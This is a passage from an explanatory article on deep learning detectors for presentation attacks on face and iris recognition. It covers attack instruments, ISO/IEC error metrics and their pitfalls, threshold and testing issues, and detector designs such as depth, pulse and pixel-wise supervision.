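# Deep learning detectors for presentation attacks on face and iris recognition, and where they fail

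## What is a presentation attack, and what does a detector decide?

Face recognition identifies people from images of their faces, and iris recognition does so from the fine texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. Phones and online services use face recognition to let users in, border agencies use both, and India's national identity programme uses iris recognition. A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead such a system by putting something false in front of its camera, for example a printed photograph, a video on a screen, a mask or a patterned contact lens. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system".

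The attack instrument is the object or altered body part presented to the camera in an attack. A bona fide presentation is a normal presentation by a person who is not trying to deceive the system. Presentation attack detection (PAD) automatically decides whether a presentation is an attack or bona fide. Many authors and vendors call it anti-spoofing or liveness detection, though liveness detection is narrower because it looks for signs of life such as a pulse or a blink.

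Researchers now mostly build detectors as neural networks and train them on examples of genuine presentations and attacks. These detectors are very accurate on images from the same collection as their training data. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) points out that their accuracy usually drops significantly on images from elsewhere.

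### From image to match

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual steps of face recognition. Software finds the face in the camera image, then turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the cropped face into a list of numbers, the template. At enrolment the system stores this template. When someone later claims to be the enrolled person, the system makes a fresh template and measures how similar the two are. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

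similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖A‖ is the length of A as a vector. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the result exceeds a preset threshold, the system accepts the claim. With a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer strangers but rejects more genuine users. This one-to-one comparison is called verification, while identification compares the new template with those of everyone enrolled.

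The network is usually a convolutional neural network. Its first layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a dark spot. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as an eye or a jawline. The last layers combine these outputs into the template or, in a network that sorts images into classes, into a score for each class.

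Training sets the filter values. It uses a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example. The training program works out how each value would have to change to lower the loss, changes all of them slightly, and repeats this over many images. For a network that separates attacks from bona fide presentations, a common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Recognition networks often use losses that compare templates instead. The triplet loss of the original FaceNet, a face recognition network, falls when two images of the same person get similar templates and an image of someone else gets a dissimilar one.

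A vision transformer is a newer type of network for the same jobs. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and at every layer updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others. The network computes the weights from the patches. Information from the forehead can therefore affect how the network processes the chin from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

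Iris recognition follows the same outline but uses a different camera and often a different template. Essentially all commercial systems illuminate the eye with near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red. Czajka and Bowyer (2018) explain in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* that the pigment melanin absorbs much visible light, so brown eyes look dark and show little texture, but in near-infrared the texture is about equally clear for everyone. The classic method, which John Daugman developed in the early 1990s, needs no neural network. It turns the texture into an iris code, typically 2,048 bits long, and compares two codes by the share of bits that differ. The best one-to-one iris matchers that Czajka and Bowyer cite rejected fewer than 1% of genuine comparisons when set so that one stranger in 100,000 would match.

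### Why a good matcher accepts a good copy

A recognition network is trained to give images of the same person similar templates despite changes in light, pose, expression and camera. A photograph of a printed photograph differs from a photograph of the living face mostly in colour, sharpness and contrast, and these differences are much like the ones the network learns to ignore. Training does not penalise the network for matching a copy, so we would expect a network that is better at ignoring irrelevant variation to match copies more readily too.

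Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, measured this on five face recognition systems without a separate attack detector: three convolutional networks (VGG-Face, LightCNN and FaceNet), a commercial product (ROC-SDK), and an older statistical method called inter-session variability modelling (ISV). The attacks came from three public collections of prints and screen replays, published between 2012 and 2016. For each system, they set two thresholds using only bona fide images, as an operator who hadn't considered attacks would. At the first, the system wrongly accepts strangers and wrongly rejects genuine users at equal rates. At the second, which is stricter, only 0.1% of strangers match. They then enrolled a separate group of people and presented attacks showing those same people. The table gives their results for the three collections combined.

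| System | Attacks matched, equal-error threshold | Attacks matched, stricter threshold | Genuine presentations rejected, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 97.0% | 92.7% | 3.8% |
| LightCNN | 99.8% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| FaceNet | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| ROC-SDK | 87.8% | 84.5% | 6.7% |
| ISV | 94.4% | 36.1% | 45.0% |

The stricter threshold made little difference for the three networks, because the copies scored in the same range as the real people. Only ISV rejected most attacks, and at that setting it also rejected nearly half of its genuine users.

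Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability rises with recognition accuracy. Five systems are too few to establish a general law, and ROC-SDK failed to produce templates for some images, which may have lowered its figure. Still, other research is consistent with their conclusion. Ibsen and colleagues summarise several studies of prints and replays in which, with few exceptions, the systems matched over 90% of attacks. The exception they single out is again ISV, so their summary is not entirely independent evidence for the link with accuracy. In *Smartphone Multi-modal Biometric Authentication* (2019), FaceNet matched 100% of face attacks, and a recogniser for images of the eye region matched 99.8%.

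All this depends on the copy being good. Makeup that imitates another person's face is a much rougher likeness than a photograph, so it matches less often. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) reports that 6.3% of makeup attacks matched at a threshold where 0.1% of strangers match, and 17.1% matched at a threshold where 1% do.

### Two aims and their instruments

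The attacks described so far are impersonation, in which the attacker wants to pass for somebody else. The other common aim is concealment, in which attackers want to avoid being matched to their own record, for instance on a watchlist. Boyd, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, consider impersonation harder because it requires a match with a known person, while concealment only needs the match to fail. Czajka and Bowyer add a hybrid that the standard terminology does not explicitly cover, in which someone enrols an identity that belongs to no real person and uses it later.

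Attackers use prints mainly for impersonation. A print is flat and still, and printing loses fine detail. Prints and screens are the most common instruments used against face recognition. Iris prints have worked less reliably. In a 2006 experiment that Czajka and Bowyer recount, two commercial iris cameras matched printed irises to the real person's record in 15.6% and 86.7% of attempts. Those cameras are long out of date, but the gap between them shows that a match rate depends on the system as much as on the instrument.

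Replayed video adds movement, so a check for blinking is no longer enough. Screens leave their own traces, such as moiré, the wavy interference pattern that appears when a camera photographs a grid of pixels. Replay attacks are mostly a problem for face systems and for experimental iris systems that work in visible light. Commercial iris cameras rely on near-infrared light, and an ordinary phone display emits so little of it that they record almost nothing.

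Masks range from flat paper to hard resin and silicone. Three-dimensional masks have the depth that prints and screens lack, so a depth camera is much less useful against them, but mask materials reflect light differently from skin. Makeup and plastic surgery alter the face itself and can also make a person harder to recognise.

Artificial eyes can look convincing even in near-infrared, but Czajka and Bowyer knew of no successful impersonation with one, because its maker would have to copy another person's iris pattern in fine detail. Research collections also include images of irises taken after death and computer-generated images of irises. An attacker would still have to print a generated image or display it on a screen to show it to a camera.

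Textured contact lenses are the main way to conceal one's identity from iris recognition. People buy them to change the look of their eyes, and the printed pattern covers much of the iris's natural texture. In *Unraveling the Effect of Textured Contact Lenses on Iris Recognition*, Yadav, Kohli and colleagues (2014) tested a commercial matcher on 202 eyes with two iris cameras, using a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.01% of comparisons between different people. Without lenses, the matcher verified 98.9% of same-eye comparisons on one camera and 99.8% on the other. When the second image showed a textured lens, the rates were 22.1% and 36.4%. Czajka and Bowyer's survey reports numbers like these as the drop in the verification rate, but in the original table they are the verification rates with the lenses.

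A textured lens does not reliably give its wearer a stable new identity. When both images showed textured lenses, verification reached only 50.4% and 63.3%. The lens shifts on the eye, and the mixture of printed and natural texture changes from image to image. A lens could conceivably reproduce another person's iris, but Czajka and Bowyer knew of no successful demonstration, and neither did Boyd and colleagues two years later.

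### What the detector puts out, and where it sits

A detector scores how likely an image or video is to show a bona fide presentation. An operator or vendor sets a threshold, and the system treats any presentation that scores below it as an attack (or above it, if the system scores the likelihood of an attack instead). At any threshold, some attacks may get through and some real people may be turned away, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

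The detector's score doesn't depend on the person's identity or intent, although the standard defines a presentation attack by intent. Patterned contact lenses produce the same image whether someone wears them for looks or to hide their identity. In practice, researchers label their data by the object in the image. This does little harm for lenses, because images of them match so poorly that Yadav and colleagues recommend rejecting them before recognition regardless of intent.

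Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to join a detector to a matcher. In a serial arrangement, the detector runs first, and only presentations that pass it reach the matcher. This reduces the matcher's workload, but the delays add up. In a parallel arrangement, both run at once, and a fusion rule combines their scores into one decision. This is faster, but a careless rule could accept a good copy because its very high match score makes up for a poor detector score. A designer could also run the detector last, only on presentations that have matched. Such a system would still catch impersonation but would never examine a successful concealment attack, because that attack produces no match.

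Remote identity checks, such as those for opening a bank account by phone, have three parts: the detector, a check that the identity document is authentic, and a face match between the selfie and the document's photograph (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*).

They also separate passive from active detection. A passive system judges an image or video already captured by the camera. An active system requires something to happen during capture, such as a blink or a turn of the head. Active checks can stop many attacks, such as those using a still photograph, but they take time and need the user's cooperation. In iris work, "active" has a somewhat wider meaning. Czajka and Bowyer use it for any extra stimulation of the eye, so a camera that adds further wavelengths of light counts as active even if the user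 does nothing. Their passive examples include analysing the texture of a single image and looking for the small spontaneous changes in the size of a living pupil.

Special sensors for heat, depth or near-infrared light also tend to detect face attacks well. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that most systems lack them because they are expensive, so most research has gone into software for the cameras people already have.

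### Attacks that never pass the camera

Every kind of detector described here works only on attacks presented to the camera. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues identify seven points where someone can attack a recognition system, and the camera is one of them. The other six are inside the system and include the matcher, the template database and the channels between modules. An attacker needs internal access to reach these, and the defences are ordinary computer security measures, such as protected channels and equipment.

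Deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, can be used in both presentation attacks and injection attacks. Playing a deepfake on a screen in front of the camera is a presentation attack, and the resulting footage may show the usual traces of a screen, such as moiré and glare. Feeding the same file into the data stream through software that poses as a camera is an injection attack. The injected video lacks those traces because no camera filmed a screen, so a detector that depends on them has no signal to detect. A low error rate against prints, replays and masks is therefore no evidence of safety against injection. *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing*, a set of slides by Zakariyya from the Alan Turing Institute, lists virtual-camera injection among the threats that the tests of a face detector did not yet cover.

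## How are a detector's errors counted?

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a separate rate for each of a detector's two kinds of error. Its current edition is *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023).

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one type of instrument that the detector accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that it rejects. Let s be the detector's score, higher for presentations that look more genuine, and let τ be the threshold. Then:

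APCER(τ), for one type = (attacks of that type with s ≥ τ) / (all attacks of that type)

BPCER(τ) = (bona fide presentations with s < τ) / (all bona fide presentations)

A "type" here is what the standard calls a species, a class of instruments made by the same method but showing different people's features.

Some presentations produce no score, for instance because the software fails on the image. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 face detectors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and counted every such failure as a detected attack. This rule raises a detector's BPCER when the software fails on real people and lowers its APCER when the software fails on attacks.

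### Several types of attack

Suppose a detector rejects 10 of 1,000 bona fide presentations, giving it a BPCER of 1%. It accepts 9 of 900 prints and 40 of 100 masks, so its APCER is 1% for prints and 40% for masks. These two APCERs can be combined into one rate in several ways. The last column of the table averages each result with the 1% BPCER.

| How the attack types are combined | APCER | Mean of APCER and BPCER |
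|---|---|---|
| Pool all 1,000 attacks | 4.9% | 2.95% |
| Average the two types equally | 20.5% | 10.75% |
| Take the worst type | 40% | 20.5% |

The pooled rate mostly reflects the detector's performance on prints, because the tester presented nine times as many prints as masks. With 100 prints and 900 masks, the same detector would have a pooled APCER of 36.1%.

The standard therefore requires a separate APCER for each type. For a single security figure, it recommends the worst APCER among types within a stated attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The Czech edition, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), gives the reason that an attacker would probably use whatever is most likely to work. Attackers who knew less than the testers and chose at random would have a lower success rate than the worst-case figure.

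ISO/IEC illustrates the problem with two systems and ten types of attack, each presented 100 times. The first system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each type. If attackers can use the tenth type, the first system is less secure, because they would get through every time. If something else keeps that type out, the first system is better. Readers can work this out only if the rates are reported separately for each type.

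The worst case is less suitable for a contest, where one difficult attack type could decide the ranking. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020) therefore ranked entries by an average weighted by the number of samples of each type. The choice of weights also affects the result, and the 2023 edition had two winners, one for each way of weighting the types.

### Single-number summaries

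Researchers often want one number for both kinds of error. The half total error rate (HTER) is their mean at a given threshold:

HTER(τ) = ½ × [APCER(τ) + BPCER(τ)]

*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses this formula with all attacks pooled. The average classification error rate (ACER) has the same form:

ACER = ½ × (APCER + BPCER)

Authors use different APCERs to calculate ACER, so the same detector could have an ACER of 2.95%, 10.75% or 20.5%, as the table shows.

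An average would be a poor summary even if there were only one type of attack. A detector that accepts 20% of attacks and rejects no real users has an ACER of 10%, and so does one that accepts no attacks and rejects 20% of real users. A bank might well prefer the stricter detector, while an operator of busy airport gates might prefer the more lenient one. The 2017 edition of the standard deprecated ACER, and a report that aggregates APCER and BPCER does not conform to the 2023 edition.

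Papers still report ACER. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) notes that the standard has deprecated it and includes it for comparison with older work. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) presents ACER as "following ISO/IEC 30107-3", but only the two error rates it averages follow that standard.

The detection equal error rate (D-EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal:

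D-EER = APCER(τ*) = BPCER(τ*)

Researchers find τ* by trying every threshold on the test scores. The two rates may never be exactly equal in a finite test, so researchers use the threshold where they are closest.

The standard does allow one single figure, which is BPCER at a fixed APCER. The tester finds the threshold at which the detector accepts, say, 5% of attacks and reports how many bona fide presentations it rejects there:

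BPCER20 = BPCER(τ), where τ is chosen so that APCER(τ) = 5%

The 20 in BPCER20 stands for one attack in twenty, or an APCER of 5%. BPCER10 and BPCER100 are measured at an APCER of 10% and 1%. Busch, who convenes a working group of the ISO/IEC biometrics committee, recommends these figures in *Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) and advises against both the equal error rate and HTER.

All these rates describe the detector alone. To impersonate someone, an attacker must also get past the matcher. For complete verification systems, the standard defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attacks of one type that the whole system accepts. In the example, 40% of masks got past the detector. If the matcher accepted 90% of those, the IAPAR for masks would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. The standard requires testers of complete systems to report the sum of IAPAR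 and the share of genuine users rejected, although it forbids a similar aggregate for the detector alone.

### When attacks are rare

Error rates don't depend on how common attacks are, but the meaning of an alarm does. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is an attack, and that attackers use prints and masks in the same proportions as the test. A million sessions then include 1,000 attacks, and the detector flags 951 of them at the pooled APCER of 4.9%. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 bona fide sessions, which is 9,990. Only 951 of the 10,941 flagged sessions are attacks, or about 9%. If π is the share of sessions that are attacks, the general formula is:

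share of flagged sessions that are attacks = π(1 − APCER) / [π(1 − APCER) + (1 − π)BPCER]

Most of the people this system stops are honest. The alarm is still informative, because a flagged session is about 87 times as likely to be an attack as an average session. But if all the attackers used masks, the detector would miss 400 attacks instead of 49, and under 6% of flagged sessions would be attacks.

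Catching every attack would only raise the 9% to 9.1% at the same BPCER. BPCER would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged sessions to be attacks.

This is one reason Ngan and colleagues report two figures for each detector. For uses such as airport gates, where nearly everyone is honest and staff must handle each false alarm, they fix BPCER at 1% and report APCER. For uses such as bank account access, where a missed attack is expensive, they fix APCER at 1% and report BPCER.

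### Where the threshold comes from

To find a D-EER, researchers choose the threshold using labels that mark which test images are attacks. They do the same for BPCER20 when they calculate it from the test results. Operators don't have labels for future sessions, so they must use a threshold set on earlier data.

A detector can rank presentations perfectly and still fail at a threshold chosen earlier. Suppose that with one camera every real person scores between 0.7 and 0.9, every attack scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.55. A new camera then halves all the scores, so real people score between 0.35 and 0.45 and attacks between 0.05 and 0.2. The D-EER is still zero because a threshold of 0.3 would separate the two groups without error, but at 0.55 the system rejects every real person along with every attack.

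The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, has the same limitation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bona fide presentation scores higher than a randomly chosen attack, so it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

The clearest real example comes from speech. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a synthetic-speech detector that had an equal error rate of 0.21% on the collection it was trained for. On recordings from a different source, its equal error rate was 11.2%, but at the threshold from the original collection it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of fakes, for an HTER of 39.5%. They also prove that no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can change the equal error rate, so it can't be used to detect a bad threshold or confirm that one has been fixed.

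Zhou and Wang tried resetting the threshold with unlabelled data from the new source, treating the highest-scoring quarter of recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake. This reduced the HTER on the new recordings from 39.5% to 24.4%. On another collection, in which 96% of the recordings were fake, the method accepted every fake. The same assumption would be just as wrong for a face or iris system in ordinary use, where there would be almost no attacks.

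Iris detectors have a similar problem. In *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained small networks to detect textured contact lenses, set each network's threshold on validation images, and kept it for a test on unfamiliar lenses. Two versions of one network, differing only in image patch size, had similar D-EERs of 38.9% and 41.3%, but at their validation thresholds they accepted 47.7% and 68.5% of the attacks.

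In this case the ranking was also poor, so a better threshold would not have been enough. To hold APCER to 10% on the unfamiliar lenses, the three networks in the main comparison would have had to reject 81% to 87% of bona fide presentations.

Commercial products can also miss their target error rates. Vendors configured nine face detectors for a BPCER of 1%, but Howard and colleagues measured 66% for one of them on one phone in low light.

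It is fairer to choose the threshold on separate development images and freeze it before the test, as *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* do. An HTER figure means little unless readers know where the threshold came from. If it came from the equal-error point of the test set, the HTER is the same as the D-EER. Zhou and Wang recommend reporting HTER, or the two separate error rates, at a carried-over threshold alongside the equal error rate. The separate rates seem more useful, since an operator could not tell from 39.5% alone that almost all of the errors fell on genuine speakers.

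### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a detector accepts none of 150 attacks, the sort of result that certification letters for face detectors report. If the true APCER is p and the tries are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^150. At p = 2% that is about 5%, so the test cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 2% at 95% confidence. After n tries without an accepted attack, the upper bound is:

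p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

It takes 299 clean tries to bring the bound below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

Rates above zero are also uncertain. In the worked example, 10 rejections among 1,000 bona fide presentations give a 95% interval for BPCER of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The 40 accepted masks out of 100 give an interval of about 30% to 50%, again assuming independent tries.

Repeated tries with the same object are not independent. If a detector rejects a particular mask because of its surface, it will probably reject the same mask again a minute later. ISO/IEC therefore ties the uncertainty of an error rate to the number of objects and people in the test. A test that presents each of 15 masks ten times has 150 tries, but if each mask always gave the same result, it would have only 15 independent observations. If the detector made no errors, the upper bound on its error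 rate would then be 18% instead of 2%. Real tests probably fall between these extremes.

The number of people in a test also matters. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) warns that a large number of pairs does not necessarily hold much independent information. It includes a face-matching test with 47 genuine pairs from only nine people.

Published confidence intervals can be too narrow when they treat several images of one eye as separate evidence. This is probably true of the intervals in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, which Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) calculate by repeatedly resampling the scores of individual iris images. They note that a narrow interval means only that the measured rate is stable, not that performance is good.

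More tries cannot make up for types of attack that the tester left out. Testers can draw a representative sample of users but not of attack instruments, because nobody has a complete list of possible instruments. Under the standard, a detector's results therefore give no information about how well it detects attacks outside the test. ISO/IEC adds that another laboratory may get a different APCER even for the same type of attack, because the tester's skill affects the result.

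### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test runs every detector on the same fixed set of stored images or videos. It is cheap and repeatable. Ngan and colleagues ran one such test with about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 bona fide presentations. The test could not show how a detector would work with a live camera and a user trying to follow instructions.

A scenario test collects new presentations from volunteers in a simulation of the intended use. Howard and colleagues recruited 634 people to take pictures with three models of phone, under controlled lighting or through an app that captured the image automatically. Scenario tests cost more and are harder to repeat exactly, but they include errors caused by the capture process. They may also be the only option for a detector with special sensors. ISO/IEC notes that stored data from one system may not suit another, and that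 even a slight change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

An operational test measures a system in service, with its real users and surroundings. This is the most realistic setting, but APCER is hard to measure there because a successful attack looks like an ordinary session in the records unless someone later discovers the fraud. Testers can stage their own attacks, but the result then depends on which attacks they choose.

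Academic papers on passive face detectors mostly use technology tests on public datasets. Howard and colleagues point out a further drawback of testing commercial products this way. Developers can train on the public images, and their detectors will then do better on those images than on new ones. The NIST evaluation avoided this by withholding its images from developers.

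## How do neural networks tell a live face from a copy?

To copy a face, someone records the person, then prints the recording or shows it on a screen. The camera under attack films this copy, so its image is degraded by two captures and one reproduction. Liu, Jourabloo and Liu (2018), in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing*, list the visible results: lost skin detail, distorted colours, moiré patterns, deformed shapes and artefacts such as reflections.

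Some of these traces come from the material of the copy. Printers produce tones with tiny dots, which a sharp camera may record as a regular grain, and the pixel grid of a screen produces moiré. Paper and glass also reflect light differently from skin.

Shape and changes over time are two more cues. A print or screen is flat, while the nose of a live face is closer to the camera than the cheeks. Live skin also changes colour very slightly as blood flow varies with each heartbeat, and software can recover this signal from ordinary video using a technique called remote photoplethysmography. Paper doesn't produce this signal, but a replayed video may still contain the pulse of the person in it, so checking for a pulse works better against prints and masks than against replays.

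Most of the traces that distinguish a copy from a live face are faint. Yu, Qin and colleagues note in their 2021 survey, *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing*, that even people find them hard to see, and that they are unrelated to the person's identity. A network can use hairstyle and face shape to sort photographs by gender, but not to detect a good copy, which preserves both.

### One label for the whole image

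The simplest detector sorts images into two classes. Its input is a cropped face, which a convolutional network reduces to a single number z. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into an estimated probability that the presentation is bona fide. The training target y is 1 for a bona fide presentation and 0 for an attack, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

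One of the two terms is always zero, so this is the two-class form of the earlier loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

According to the survey, the first detector of this kind trained end to end was an eight-layer network from 2014 by Yang and colleagues. Such networks easily memorised the small face datasets available, so later researchers often started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, and adjusted it to tell live faces from copies.

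The training loss depends only on whether the answer is right, so any feature that separates the two classes will lower it. Liu and colleagues give the screen bezel as an example. If the bezel is visible in the training replays, a network can learn to detect bezels instead of moiré patterns, and it will then fail on replays where no bezel is visible. The network's single output also doesn't show what the decision was based on.

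Many papers report in-dataset results on OULU-NPU, a 2017 collection of prints and screen replays filmed with six phones. It has four protocols. Protocol 1 changes the lighting and background between training and test, Protocol 2 the printers and screens, Protocol 3 the phone, and Protocol 4 all of these together. The usual score is ACER, calculated from the highest APCER among the attack types.

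A plain binary classifier can do quite well on Protocol 4. In *Revisiting Pixel-Wise Supervision for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with only binary labels and measured an ACER of 7.1%. This was lower than the 9.5% achieved by a more elaborate detector that Liu and colleagues had published two years earlier.

### A depth map and a pulse

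Liu and colleagues replaced the binary label with two targets based on known differences between live faces and copies, so that the network would not simply use whatever cue happened to separate the classes. This approach is called auxiliary supervision.

The first training target is a depth map. A convolutional network takes one 256 × 256 pixel colour frame and outputs a 32 × 32 grid of depth values. For a live face, software fits a three-dimensional face model to the image and calculates the target from it, with 1 for the point nearest the camera and 0 for the farthest. For a print or replay, every target value is 0. Training reduces the difference between the output and the target over all 1,024 positions.

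Unlike a depth camera, the network does not measure depth directly. A good photograph contains the same shading as the face it shows, so ordinary software for estimating depth from a single image would produce a protruding nose for both. The network must therefore use another cue, such as a difference in texture, to output a flat map for the copy. Liu and colleagues call the result "pseudo-depth". It improves on a single label because the network must give an answer for every part of the face, and a bezel at the edge of the picture does little to help it estimate the depth of a cheek.

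The second target is a pulse signal. A registration step lines up features from a short sequence of frames so that the same patch of skin stays in the same place when the head moves. A recurrent network then processes the frames in order, carrying information from one to the next. The target for a live video is 50 numbers that give the strength of the pulse signal at different frequencies, and for a copy all 50 are zero. To get a clean target, Liu and colleagues measured each person's pulse on the forehead in a video without movement or lighting changes, and used that measurement for all live videos of the person.

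At test time the detector adds up the two outputs:

score = ‖f‖² + 0.015 × ‖D‖²

Here f is the estimated pulse spectrum, D is the estimated depth map, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A live face should get a high score, and a copy would score zero if the network responded perfectly.

The main version used only five frames, because longer sequences did not fit in memory at full image size. If the frames are consecutive, at 30 frames a second they cover about a sixth of a second, much less than one heartbeat. The network can hardly be measuring a heart rate from that, and more likely learned some other difference between live and copied video. With smaller images, lengthening the sequences from five frames to 20 in training and testing reduced ACER on Protocol 2 from 4.2% to 3.0%.

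To find out what each target contributed, Liu and colleagues trained several versions on 20 people from their own dataset, Spoof in the Wild (SiW), and tested them on OULU-NPU. The table gives the true detection rate at two false detection rates.

| Training target | At 1% false detections | At 10% false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 8.5% | 71.4% |
| Depth | 40.2% | 78.5% |
| Depth and pulse, without registration | 39.4% | 67.5% |
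| Depth and pulse, with registration | 45.8% | 81.0% |

Depth made a large difference at the strict setting and a modest one at the looser setting. The pulse target helped only when the features were aligned.

When trained and tested on OULU-NPU, the full detector had an ACER of 1.6% on Protocol 1. Liu and colleagues also examined 31 errors on Protocol 2. The depth map alone would have been wrong in 29 of them, and the pulse alone in 13. These counts leave out cases that the combined score got right, so they do not show which output was more accurate overall.

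### Why a worn mask is different

A flat target depth map is physically correct for a print or a screen, because the object in front of the camera is flat and a live face is not. But a worn mask has a nose, cheeks and a chin at roughly the right distances. A network that had learned to recover true shape would output a face-shaped map for it, and the detector would accept the mask.

Researchers can still include masks in the training set and give them a flat depth map as the target, but that map misrepresents the mask's shape. It works only as an attack label repeated at every position, and the network has to find differences in material or texture to reproduce it. In their survey, Yu and colleagues also object that depth labels are unreasonable for attacks with real depth, such as masks and mannequins.

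Networks trained to predict depth can still detect some masks. In *Revisiting Pixel-Wise Supervision*, Yu and colleagues tested one on attack types left out of its training data, which still included other kinds of mask labelled as flat. Its equal error rate was 7.4% on silicone masks and 20.5% on transparent ones. Since the silicone masks were not flat, the network must have used something other than shape.

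A pulse signal is in principle more useful for detecting masks, because a mask covers the skin. But it is hard to get a reliable signal from a short video of someone who may be moving.

### A label for every region

Making depth targets takes a face model and extra computation for every live training image, and the results are only estimates. George and Marcel (2019) argued in *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* that a detector doesn't need depth targets, because it only has to decide whether each region belongs to a bona fide presentation or an attack. They also wanted the detector to work from single frames, since a phone user will not wait for a long video.

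Their network, DeepPixBiS, takes a face image of 224 × 224 pixels. Eight layers from DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, reduce it to a 14 × 14 grid. A final filter turns each of the 196 cells into a probability. The target is 1 in every cell for a bona fide image and 0 in every cell for an attack. A further layer combines the cells into one ordinary binary output, and the total loss gives equal weight to both:

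L = 0.5 × (mean cross-entropy over the 196 cells) + 0.5 × (cross-entropy of the single output)

At test time the score is simply the mean of the 196 probabilities.

All cells have the same target, so the grid contains no more information than a single label. What changes is how much one isolated clue can lower the loss. Suppose a bezel is visible to only ten cells, which then give the correct label a probability of 0.99, while the other 186 stay at 0.5. The mean loss over the grid is 0.66, barely below the 0.69 of pure guessing. A classifier with one output could use the same bezel to bring its loss down to 0.01. With the grid, the network has to find evidence across the whole face. (Each cell does see more than its own square of the image, so the protection is not complete.)

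DeepPixBiS made no errors on Replay-Mobile, another collection of prints and replays. On Protocol 1 of OULU-NPU, it had an ACER of 0.4%, compared with 32.3% for local binary patterns, a hand-designed texture measure. But on Protocol 4 its ACER was 25.0%, far worse than that of the depth and pulse detector, and varied depending on which phone was left out of training, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

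Yu and colleagues compared targets on the same networks, again on Protocol 4, and their results do not show that depth is the better target. With ResNet50, the ACER was 7.1% for the binary label, 6.3% for a grid of binary labels and 9.8% for a depth map. With a network designed for depth, it was 6.9% for the depth map and 7.5% for the grid. The standard deviations were between 2.9 and 5.1 points, so most of these differences are too small to rank the targets. Adding coarser grids of 4 × 4, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 cells to the original 8 × 8 lowered the ACER of ResNet50 from 6.3% to 4.4%.

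When an attack covers only part of the face, as printed glasses do, labelling every cell in the grid "attack" mislabels the many cells that show real skin. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (2021) identifies these noisy labels as a possible cause of poorer performance on partial attacks. George and Marcel had suggested marking the attacked region by hand, which gives correct labels but takes more work.

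*Wild Face Anti-Spoofing Challenge 2023* (2023) describes another family of methods, generative supervision, which does not use an expert-designed target for attacks. In one version, the network must output an empty "trace" image for a live face, but the trace for a copy can contain anything. People can inspect these traces to see what the network reacted to. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, the lack of a fixed target also makes it easier for the network to learn irrelevant patterns such as sensor noise.

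### Comparing each pixel with its neighbours

The designs so far changed the training target. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Searching Central Difference Convolutional Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing*, kept the depth target and changed the filters. They argued that ordinary convolutional networks describe fine detail poorly and fail easily when the lighting changes.

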